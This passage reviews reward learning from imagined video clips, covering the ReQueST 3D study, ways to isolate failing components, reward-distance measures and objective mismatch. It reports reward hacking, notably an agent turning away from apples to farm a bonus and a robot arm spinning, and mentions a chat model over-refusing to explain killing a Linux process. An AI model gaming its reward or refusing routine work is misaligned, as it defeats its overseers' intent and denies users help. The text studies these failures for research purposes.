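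At 60 frames a second, a 50-frame clip lasts less than a second, so all 700 clips show less than ten minutes of behaviour. Drawing the curves took about 60 times as long as the behaviour they cover. The researchers also trained a small reward model on the curves, looked at those it fitted worst, corrected any errors and repeated the process until they found no more problems. The table doesn't list any time for this checking.

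Curves can't be used to test the Bradley-Terry formula, because nobody chooses between clips. The instructions also specified how bad the edge was compared with missing an apple, so the contractors only estimated distances in blurry video and applied that rule. The experiment therefore tests whether people can apply a given standard to imagined behaviour, which they must be able to do before their judgments of that behaviour can be used to learn what they want.

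The contractor was told to draw 0 if a clip became too blurred to follow, which may have let some unsafe plans score too well. Because 0 is better than −1, a plan whose clip blurs just before the edge would look safer than one whose clip shows the edge clearly. Rahtz and colleagues don't report this happening, but a planner that searches for high scores could find such cases.

### The hand-written bonus

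The curves reward being close to an apple, so eating one makes the reward disappear. The planner looks 100 steps ahead and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99. Standing next to an apple for the whole plan is worth up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1} \approx 63.4,$$

while standing there for ten steps and then eating it is worth about 9.6. An agent that maximised the learned reward would never eat.

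Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by hand. A program adds 100 points whenever the predicted reward reaches 0.7 or more and then, within 15 steps, falls to 0.1 or less:

$$\hat r_t \ge 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat r_{t+j} \le 0.1 \ \text{ for some } j \le 15.$$

The idea is that a nearby apple vanished because the agent ate it. In the example, the bonus raises the value of eating from 9.6 to about 100.

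The agent found another way to make the apple vanish. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left the picture, then turned back and did it again, collecting the bonus each time. This is reward hacking, but the reward model could have scored every frame correctly, with a high reward for an apple in front of the agent and 0 for a view without apples. The mistake was in the bonus rule that the researchers had added to the reward model's scores.

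The planner made this trick easy to find because each plan it considers is a random number of turns in one direction followed by forward steps. If the agent starts beside an apple, a plan of only turns would collect the bonus every time the apple left the view, whereas eating the apple would collect it once.

The bonus also changes the balance between apples and danger. Safety comes first in the instructions, but a plan loses at most 18 points for 20 steps right beside the edge and gains nearly 100 for an early apple. A drop in predicted reward from 0.7 to −1 also satisfies the rule, so a plan that takes the agent from an apple to the edge within 15 steps would earn the bonus even if the agent ate nothing. This matters most in the small arenas, where the edge is closest to the apples. Rahtz and colleagues report the turning trick but not this one.

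They conclude that researchers should decide at the start whether the reward model needs a memory. A single image can't show that the agent has just eaten an apple. Switching to preferences would not have solved this if the reward model still scored one image at a time. It would give the same total to a clip in which the agent eats the apple and one in which the apple slips out of view at the same moment, however often people preferred the first. People drawing curves for a task with several stages face a related problem. They must either use a separate scale for each stage, with some rule to join the stages, or remember everything that happened earlier in the episode.

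### Acting in the game

To plan, the agent samples 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each. It predicts the images each sequence would produce, scores them with the reward model and the bonus, executes the first 50 actions of the best sequence, and plans again. Rahtz and colleagues had used a gradient to improve action sequences when generating clips, but they couldn't do so here because the bonus jumps from 0 to 100.

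Planning was so slow that a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with the work spread over 50 machines. The delay doesn't matter in a game that pauses while the agent plans, but a robot acting in real time would need planning about 60 times as fast.

### Two apples out of three

For each environment, the researchers trained three reward models on the same curves, starting from different random weights, and did five runs of 100 episodes with each. They report the median of these 15 runs. The spread between runs shows how much the results vary by chance in reward model training and in the episodes, but not how much they would change with other contractors or a retrained environment model.

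The table shows the results in the cliff-edge task.

| Agent | Where its reward came from | Apples eaten, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 1 |
| ReQueST with state labels | People labelling imagined frames | Barely 1 |
| ReQueST with reward curves | People drawing curves, plus the hand-written bonus | 2 |
| Model-free agent (R2D2) | The game's true reward | 3 |

The random agent is a fairer baseline than its name suggests. The researchers designed it for this task and chose the settings that led it to eat the most apples. It moved in much the same pattern of turns and forward steps as the plans ReQueST evaluated, so the second apple must come largely from choosing well between plans. The random agent also fell off in about half of its episodes.

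The missing apple may often have been the one behind the gate. Neither the curves nor the bonus rewards stepping on the switch. Each plan also contains only one turn, so it reaches both the switch and the apple only if they lie roughly in line.

The model-free agent ate everything, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, which would be 45 to 300 when compared with 900 falls. Contractors caused all of ReQueST's unsafe events while exploring, and the researchers had not tried very hard to prevent them. The researchers expect the number to come close to zero with more careful contractors.

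This is good evidence that the whole procedure reduces accidents compared with ordinary trial and error. It is much weaker evidence about human feedback, because the two agents differ in nearly everything. R2D2 had the true reward but had to discover the cliff. ReQueST got its reward from people, but it also got recordings from twenty people who knew from the start to avoid the edge. Most of the reduction in falls must come from those recordings. To isolate the effect of the feedback, a researcher could keep the recordings, the environment model and the planner, and train a second reward model on curves that a program calculates by replaying each clip's actions in the game. If that agent ate three apples, the third would be the performance lost by using human feedback instead.

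R2D2 is also a weak baseline for safety. It received a penalty of only −1 for a fall, and larger penalties of −5 and −10 stopped it from learning the task. Methods designed for safe exploration limit how often the agent may break a constraint. Rahtz and colleagues say a comparison with such a method, using a constraint learned from people, would be invaluable, but they didn't run one.

ReQueST was the only agent that could do the blocks task. R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which set its reward permanently high and far outweighed the reward for apples. The design made this likely, because R2D2 received its reward through the blocks and no penalty for touching them. ReQueST's reward came from contractors, so it gained nothing by moving a block. This advantage is real, but it doesn't depend on imagining trajectories, and any agent that learns from people outside the environment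 would share it. ReQueST still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, mainly in the small arenas, where the blocks are in the way.

### Learning about a fall that nobody recorded

Contractors sometimes fell, so the environment model's training data included a few accidents. This left open whether ReQueST could recognise a danger that nobody had recorded. To test this, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe event, retrained the environment model, generated new clips, collected new curves and retrained the reward model. The new agents were about as safe as the old ones in both tasks.

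This is the most direct test so far of the claim that a learner can judge dangerous states correctly without visiting them. The claim held because the recordings still showed the approach to the danger. Contractors had walked near the edge without falling, and the people drawing curves were told to give −1 for being too close. The reward model only had to learn that a nearby edge is bad. It didn't need to recognize a fall, and the environment model didn't need to predict one correctly.

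Some dangers have no such lead-up. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, with no intermediate states between a firm grip and a broken cup. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, in the hope that the environment model generalises. Rewarding the robot for keeping its grip closed might also be enough. A reward for safe behaviour alone would not be enough in the blocks task, because the blocks stand between the agent and the apples and the agent needs a reason to go around them.

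Kazantzidis and colleagues later gave the opposite advice, recommending that the recordings include past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they would instead count being near the cliff as the unsafe state, as the contractors did in their curves.

### Why state labels nearly failed

The researchers also repeated the procedure with the labels from the original ReQueST. A contractor marked a frame "good" when the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" when it was near the edge or a block, and "neutral" otherwise. This reward model took five frames at a time as input so that it could detect an apple disappearing. The agent using it ate barely one apple per episode, no better than an agent acting at random.

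Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had to learn the task from those few successes, whereas a curve gives it information whenever an apple is in view. They also suspect that the search for better clips got stuck, since small changes to the actions would not have changed the predicted label. They could not check this because their label-based reward models were too poor.

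The result shows only that labels were worse as this experiment used them. A person driving inside the learned simulator, as in DROPJ, could have produced a hundred successes in an afternoon. Labels for "apple close" and "apple far" would also have provided some of the information in the curves.

Preferences would have fallen somewhere in between. If a program had drawn 500 random pairs from the same clips, only about 20 would have included a clip of the agent eating an apple. But people could also have preferred clips of the agent walking towards one, so the reward model could have learned from many of the other pairs too. Nobody has run this comparison in the 3D game.

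### How much more data would help

The researchers trained the reward model on different fractions of the curves to see how it depends on the amount of feedback. The number of apples eaten stopped rising after roughly 250 curves, which would take less than four hours to draw at the reported rate. This plateau doesn't show that 250 curves teach the reward perfectly, because performance could also have levelled off if the predicted images were blurred, the plans were too simple or the bonus didn't work as intended, and more curves would not have fixed any of those problems.

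For the environment model, they generated 100,000 recordings of random actions and trained 20 models on subsets of different sizes, each for about 17 days. One model failed to train properly. For the other 19, the prediction error on new recordings fell roughly as a power law,

$$L(N) \approx c\,N^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Under such a law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, so a model with less data gets gradually worse instead of suddenly failing.

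The curve is a poor guide to how many hours contractors would need to work. Random actions cover the arena differently from people asked to explore it, and the researchers measured average pixel error, which can be small even when an apple is missing. At the contractors' rate, 100,000 human recordings would take over 1,000 hours, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They judge that the improvement levels off at around 100,000 recordings, where scenes still sometimes became incoherent, and suspect that the design of their model was by then limiting further progress.

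### Shimmering apples and wrong numbers

The predicted video failed in two main ways. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. An apple could also vanish and then come back when the agent stepped away. Contractors had instructions to treat the returning apple as new, and to ignore apples that were only partly there.

The squared-error loss may have contributed to the shimmering by blending images with and without an apple. That would fit the researchers' suspicion about the design, although they don't single out the loss.

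The reward model made several kinds of mistake. In rare cases it predicted no reward for an apple in plain view. Once, the agent walked away from an apple after rejecting a plan that led to it, because the reward model had failed to score the apple. More often the predicted reward flickered along with the picture, or didn't rise steadily as the agent approached an apple. Sometimes it was slightly too low. An apple that should have scored 0.75 but scored 0.65 fell short of the 0.7 threshold, so the agent missed the 100-point bonus for eating it.

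Rahtz and colleagues think that most of these errors began in the environment model. If an apple flickers, neither a person nor a reward model can score it steadily. They add that people may also find it hard to draw exact values consistently, and that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to have the same contractors draw curves for real recordings and check whether those curves are more consistent.

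### Choosing a reward model by its results

The researchers expected to choose the reward model's settings by its error on curves held back from training, but this error poorly predicted how many apples the agent ate. The clips came from random or optimised actions, so they didn't represent what the agent would later see, and the bonus made the agent sensitive to differences that hardly affect an average error. Moving an agent around inside the learned simulator while watching a graph of the predicted reward worked best, but nobody could do that for hundreds of candidate settings. The researchers also tried building a careful test set by hand, but gave up because it would have taken too long for six environments.

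In the end, the researchers chose the settings by running agents in the real game and counting apples, which they acknowledge would be impossible in a real application. Choosing them this way weakens the safety result in particular, because agents with worse settings acted in the game first. The count of unsafe events in training includes only the contractors' mistakes, not any falls in those trial runs or the falls from tuning R2D2. The apple count is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the settings that scored well on it.

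A better environment model could remove the problem. If the model stayed coherent and accurate for a whole episode, researchers could run the agent inside it and count imagined falls before the agent moved in the actual environment. Rahtz and colleagues say their model was neither coherent nor accurate for that long.

### From the game to a robot

A robot version would need many people who can explore safely. Twenty contractors can easily divide the work of walking around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter, and fewer still can record the aerobatic manoeuvres from which a model would learn how the helicopter behaves upside down. The hours also don't reflect the discomfort of drawing the curves, as delays in the interface gave contractors mild motion sickness during one round. People must also be able to recognise danger. This is easy with a cliff, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that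 future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't spot in a video.

Pretraining might reduce the amount of exploration needed. The contractors' 10 million frames are about 46 hours of play. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2, a recent world model, still needed data from robots after pretraining on more than a million hours of video.

Rahtz and colleagues named a robotics task as an important next test. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or a replication of the 3D study. Kazantzidis and colleagues kept to top-down car games, and Liu and colleagues intended their method for robots but tested it in simulation. Robotics researchers have taken up separate parts of the procedure.

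The most similar work is *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), which describes a safety filter for a robot arm handling bags of sweets. The researchers labelled failures in the recordings by hand and used a world model to learn which actions lead to them. When a person operating the arm tried to lift a bag sharply by its closed end, the filter took over before the sweets spilled. The filter worked on a real robot, but people judged real recordings instead of imagined ones, and the filter only prevents failures, so a person or another program has to do the task.

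Such filters inherit the world model's weaknesses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how a model in an unfamiliar situation can wrongly predict a safe outcome, so that the filter misses even kinds of failure it has encountered before. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter's safety estimates whenever the model's predictions prove wrong during operation. In simulated tests where the researchers deliberately made observations differ from predictions, this method had the highest success rate and was much safer than two earlier filters. Because 1,286 of its 3,000 training trajectories were failures, these results don't show that a filter can be learned from safe recordings alone.

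Other work has kept the imagined clips but changed who judges them or what they judge. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), robot policies practise inside a model that generates video, and the language model GPT-4o, which is warned that the video may contain artefacts, judges from the frames whether the robot completed its instruction. In *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with robotics experience watched about 2,000 generated videos of robot arms and answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, six on physical plausibility and one on whether the robot followed its instruction. More than 12,000 of these ratings passed a final check, and the researchers trained a reward model on most of them. People can therefore judge many clips of imagined robot behaviour, though most of these ratings concern realism rather than what anyone wants the robot to do.

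Rahtz and colleagues hoped that it would become possible to check an agent inside a learned simulator before it acts, and researchers now study this as a topic of its own. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) surveys studies that run a robot's policy inside a video model and compare its predicted success rate with the real one. One common measure is the correlation between the two rates across policies. Another counts the pairs of policies that the video model ranks in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs whose real success rates are further apart.

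## Finding out which component failed

The agent in the 3D game left one apple in three, and the cause can't be determined from its score. The environment model may have predicted wrong images, the contractors may have drawn inaccurate curves, the reward model may have fitted accurate curves poorly, or the planner may never have tried a route to the third apple. A poor score in a complex environment therefore doesn't refute a claim about reward inference unless the researcher has ruled out failures in the other components.

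A good score doesn't confirm the claim either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The person prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect. If someone later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, which the person likes least. A weak planner can also hide mistakes, because a false high score does no harm until the planner finds it.

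### Swapping in the true parts

In a simulated task, researchers can replace the learned environment model, the learned reward, or both with the true version. A planner with the true environment model tries out its action sequences in a copy of the game, and one with the true reward scores them by the game's own rules. Including the agent that keeps both learned parts, this gives four agents, shown here with invented returns.

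| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| True environment model | 100 | 80 |
| Learned environment model | 70 | 40 |

Using the learned reward alone lowers the agent's score by 20 points, and using the learned environment model alone lowers it by 30. Using both lowers it by 60, which is 10 points more than the sum of the separate losses. The extra 10 points come from an interaction between the two. For example, the environment model might sometimes turn grass into a grey smear, which the reward model scores as road. The smear never appears in the true game, and the true reward would not give points for it.

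Because the two components interact, the 60 points can't be split neatly between them. A perfect environment model would add 40 points to the full system (from 40 to 80), and a perfect reward model would add 30 (from 40 to 70). These gains are the better guide to which component to repair first.

The planner scores 100 when both its predictions and its rewards are correct. If the best possible return is 120, the planner loses 20 points that no amount of feedback could recover. In a 3D game, a skilled player's score is a rough substitute for the best possible return.

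The 20 points lost with the learned reward may also have several causes. People judged imagined clips, so errors in the clips may have misled them. The researcher can test this by replaying the same action sequences in the real game and training two more reward models, one on people's answers about the replays and one on a program's answers about them. If agents that plan with the true environment model score 88 and 95 respectively with these rewards (also invented numbers), then unfaithful clips account for 8 of the lost points, human answers account for 7, and the choice of clips or the reward network accounts for the other 5. The human answers should come from several people.

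Another useful comparison is a model-free agent trained on the same finished reward model. If it does well in the real game where the planner did badly, the problem is probably in the environment model or the planner. If both do badly, the reward model and the feedback are the more likely causes. But a model-free agent may practise for millions of steps and find exploits in the reward model that a planner comparing 128 plans would miss. The model-free agent in the 3D study received the game's true reward, so it can't be used for this comparison.

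All these comparisons need repeated training runs. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, five runs per cell give each average a standard error of 4.5. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 8.9, and an interaction of 10 could easily be due to chance. With 16 runs per cell, the interaction's standard error falls to 5. Each repetition should retrain the environment model and the reward model, not just run more test episodes.

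Combining the true reward with a learned environment model is difficult even in simulation. In Car Racing, the reward rule can't score imagined states, so this test would require a model trained to approximate the rule, which would add its own errors.

Outside simulation, neither cell with a true environment model can run, because a robot can't try 128 plans from one position and return to the start after each. The cells with a true reward need a reward rule that someone can write down, and people use reward inference mostly where nobody can. That leaves the agent that learns both its environment model and its reward model. Researchers can still check its plans one by one. If the environment model predicted that a plan would end beside an apple but it ended at a wall, the environment model was wrong. If the plan ended where predicted and people disliked the result, the reward model was wrong.

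### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

The easiest way to test a reward model by itself is to measure how often it correctly predicts answers not used in training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that this test can be badly misleading in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks and trained each reward model on 52,326 program-generated comparisons. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three runs each.

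| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models had learned to rely on incidental features. In the feeding task, most training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, but ten centimetres behind it the distance is 10 and the signed difference is −10, so the reward model scored that position above feeding the person. In the reaching task, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The car probably made a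 similar mistake by treating grey as a sign of safety.

The test comparisons did not reveal the problem because they came from the same source as the training data, a good policy with varying amounts of random action added. A small average error can also hide a large error on rare frames. If one frame in 10,000 shows a trap and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, this adds only $10^2/10{,}000 = 0.01$ to the mean squared error, but an agent that enters the trap once per episode loses 10 points per episode.

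Tien and colleagues also checked whether agent training caused the failure. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave a return of 45.0 to the spinning agent trained on it and 3.4 to the competent agent, while their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. Training had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, but that reward was wrong. If the competent agent had scored higher under the learned reward, the optimiser would have been at fault. Other studies could easily include this check, since it needs only one good policy for comparison.

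Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading feature. Hiding the food from the reward model did more damage, reducing success at feeding from 97% to 4%. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view, so the view was good enough for acting but not for learning the reward. An environment model that drops small objects from its codes could cause the same failure.

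### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Ibarz and colleagues had already frozen Atari reward models and trained new agents on them as a small part of their study. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this test. In the simulated HalfCheetah task, a program supplied 2,000 comparisons while the original agent trained. The researchers kept that number fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of eight million steps. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting and trained five new agents on each finished reward model.

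More practice improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips, so comparing them provides little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent needs that information because it starts out behaving badly. The original agent needed it only early on, and had already learned to run by the time the reward model could no longer judge clumsy movement reliably.

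The team also ran two gridworld experiments. In a 10 × 10 grid, more practice did not make new agents noticeably worse, so a study confined to that grid would have missed the effect. Failures did appear in a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one room and the comparisons covered the other poorly. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. Averaging reduces false high scores from individual networks. If one network gives an unvisited cell 15 points and four give it 5, the average is 7, less than the 10 points available in the rewarded room.

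In the gridworlds, the researchers calculated the new policy directly from the learned reward, so any failure there came from the reward. The HalfCheetah result is harder to interpret, because a new agent can fail either because the reward is higher for bad behaviour or because it gives an untrained agent too little information to learn from, even if the policy that maximises it is good. Comparing the predicted returns of a good and a bad agent, as Tien and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

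Retraining can also fail with rewards learned from demonstrations rather than preferences. In a simulated maze with continuous movement, Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training an agent alongside it. That agent scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3. New agents trained on a reward learned from a program's preferences averaged −5.57 in the same maze.

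Methods that plan, such as ReQueST and DROPJ, undergo a milder version of the retraining test whenever they act. The planner keeps no behavior from earlier training and chooses every action by the current reward model's scores. But it compares only a few short plans, so it optimizes those scores less thoroughly than a new agent would.

Even a new agent's success rate can hide a mistake. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies trained with reward models that judge images. The tasks were opening drawers, in simulation and on hardware, and stacking, in simulation only. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the success rate after training showed whether a policy had learned to act on the wrong object. The scores from one reward model, Robometer, depended on the task but not on which object the instruction named. The paper recommends testing reward models on competent failures,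 such as opening the wrong drawer, and measuring outcomes without the reward model.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and its result depends partly on the learning algorithm. Another option is to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other won't work, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy.

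Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC that ignores both changes. It first removes potential shaping by calculating

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for states and an action drawn at random. In the earlier example of shaping, with $\gamma = 1$, the first term is 5 too high when the car enters a bend. If $m$ is the average potential of a random state, shaping changes the three averaged terms by $m - 5$, $-m$ and 0. The changes add up to zero, and the shaping disappears.

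EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposite. In a 3 × 3 gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best route as long as every move works as intended. The distance between them was 0.27, because only one of them contains a cliff. If the floor is slippery, the agent with the cliff reward takes a detour. Watching the agents on a dry floor would not have revealed the difference.

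A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D,$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the best policies visit some transition much more often than it appears in the chosen set. With rewards of typical size 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 16 points. If $K$ is 100, the limit rises to 1,600. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the best and worst possible agents differ by only 200 points, so a limit of 1,600 guarantees nothing.

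The researchers demonstrated this weakness in the maze with a reward they called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random behaviour, which rarely reached that spot, compared with 0.069 for the reward learned from preferences. Yet agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distances were 0.397 for Mirage and 0.057 for the learned reward, which ranked the two correctly.

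EPIC also has a problem specific to learned rewards. It draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates the reward model on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance called DARD that uses an environment model to stay close to possible transitions. In a simulated arm-reaching task, agents trained on a reward learned from a program's preferences scored 32.8, while agents trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical labels scored 82.3. When the chosen set contained transitions from random behaviour, EPIC wrongly rated the preference reward as closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD rated it as further away (0.064 against 0.050), and replacing the true environment model with a learned one hardly changed the distances (0.063 against 0.047).

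These results come from five runs in a task with a compact numerical state, and images would be a harder test. DARD also needs predictions only a step or two ahead. It got the order right, but a gap of 0.014 gives little indication that one agent will earn 50 points less. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with tiny time steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates.

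Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One member removes shaping with the values of a fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

It also averages each action's reward over the possible outcomes, so two rewards count as equal if they differ only in how they divide that average among the outcomes. It then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. In a fixed, finite environment, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss. If the distance is large, there is at least one pair of policies for which choosing by the learned reward leads to a large loss.

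The researchers compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The distance between the rewards had a correlation with the return actually lost of 0.856 for this version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In the continuous arm-reaching task, they had to use samples to estimate the distance. The estimate was 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, where the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its exact opposite, where the correct distance is 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, but their sizes were unreliable.

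All these distances require the true reward. When it is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and giving more credence to a large group that agrees. But reward models trained on the same grey roads could agree and all be wrong.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for a simpler measure, how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. Training policies would take too much computation in its long tasks, and a ranking covers all the trajectories, not just the best ones. The paper says the set must be large and diverse. The spinning arm shows that this is hard to achieve, because the set would have to include behaviour that no one expected.

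### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. Objective mismatch occurs when researchers optimise one quantity in the hope that another will also improve. Here, they train an environment model to predict the next step, but more accurate predictions don't always lead to better control. A racetrack model can be inaccurate off the road and still support good driving, while a model that is accurate on average can lead to a crash if it is wrong about one bend. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the attempts to fix this.

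Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, extended the idea to language models trained on human preferences. Developers train a reward model to agree with people's choices, train the language model to raise the reward model's score, and then judge the result with benchmarks or human ratings. They tend to assume that success at one stage carries over to the next. But reward models typically agree with only 60–75% of held-out choices, and a rising score may come from phrases that the reward model overvalues. One chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computer operation. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments of its own.

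Later measurements support part of this claim. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy on its benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, reward model accuracy correlated negatively with how well small language models performed after training. Both results concern text, and the second study used another reward model as the ground truth, so they don't show how large the mismatch is in video tasks.

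Preference learning with imagined clips has both versions of the problem. The environment model, the reward model and the planner can each improve by their own measures while the true return falls. Lambert and Calandra advise researchers to study one part while holding the others fixed, as the crossed design does. They also warn that many remedies from model-based learning rely on a true reward, which preference learning normally lacks.

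### A checklist for published studies

1. Who gave the feedback, and did they judge real or imagined clips? If a program answered, check whether it used the same formula that the learner assumes.
2. How well does the planner do with the true environment model and the true reward? Without that score, a poor result could be the planner's fault.
3. Did the researchers change one component at a time? A rival method should have the same feedback and recordings, and the count of real experience should include whatever came before reward learning.
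4. Which behaviour did they use to measure accuracy or distance? It should include trajectories from agents that optimised the learned reward.
5. Did they train a new agent on the finished reward? If it failed, check whether the learned reward prefers its behaviour to that of a competent agent.
6. What did they repeat? Several environment models, reward models and labellers tell more than many episodes with one of each.
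7. Did they choose the settings by the same score that they report, and does the safety count include accidents during those trial runs?
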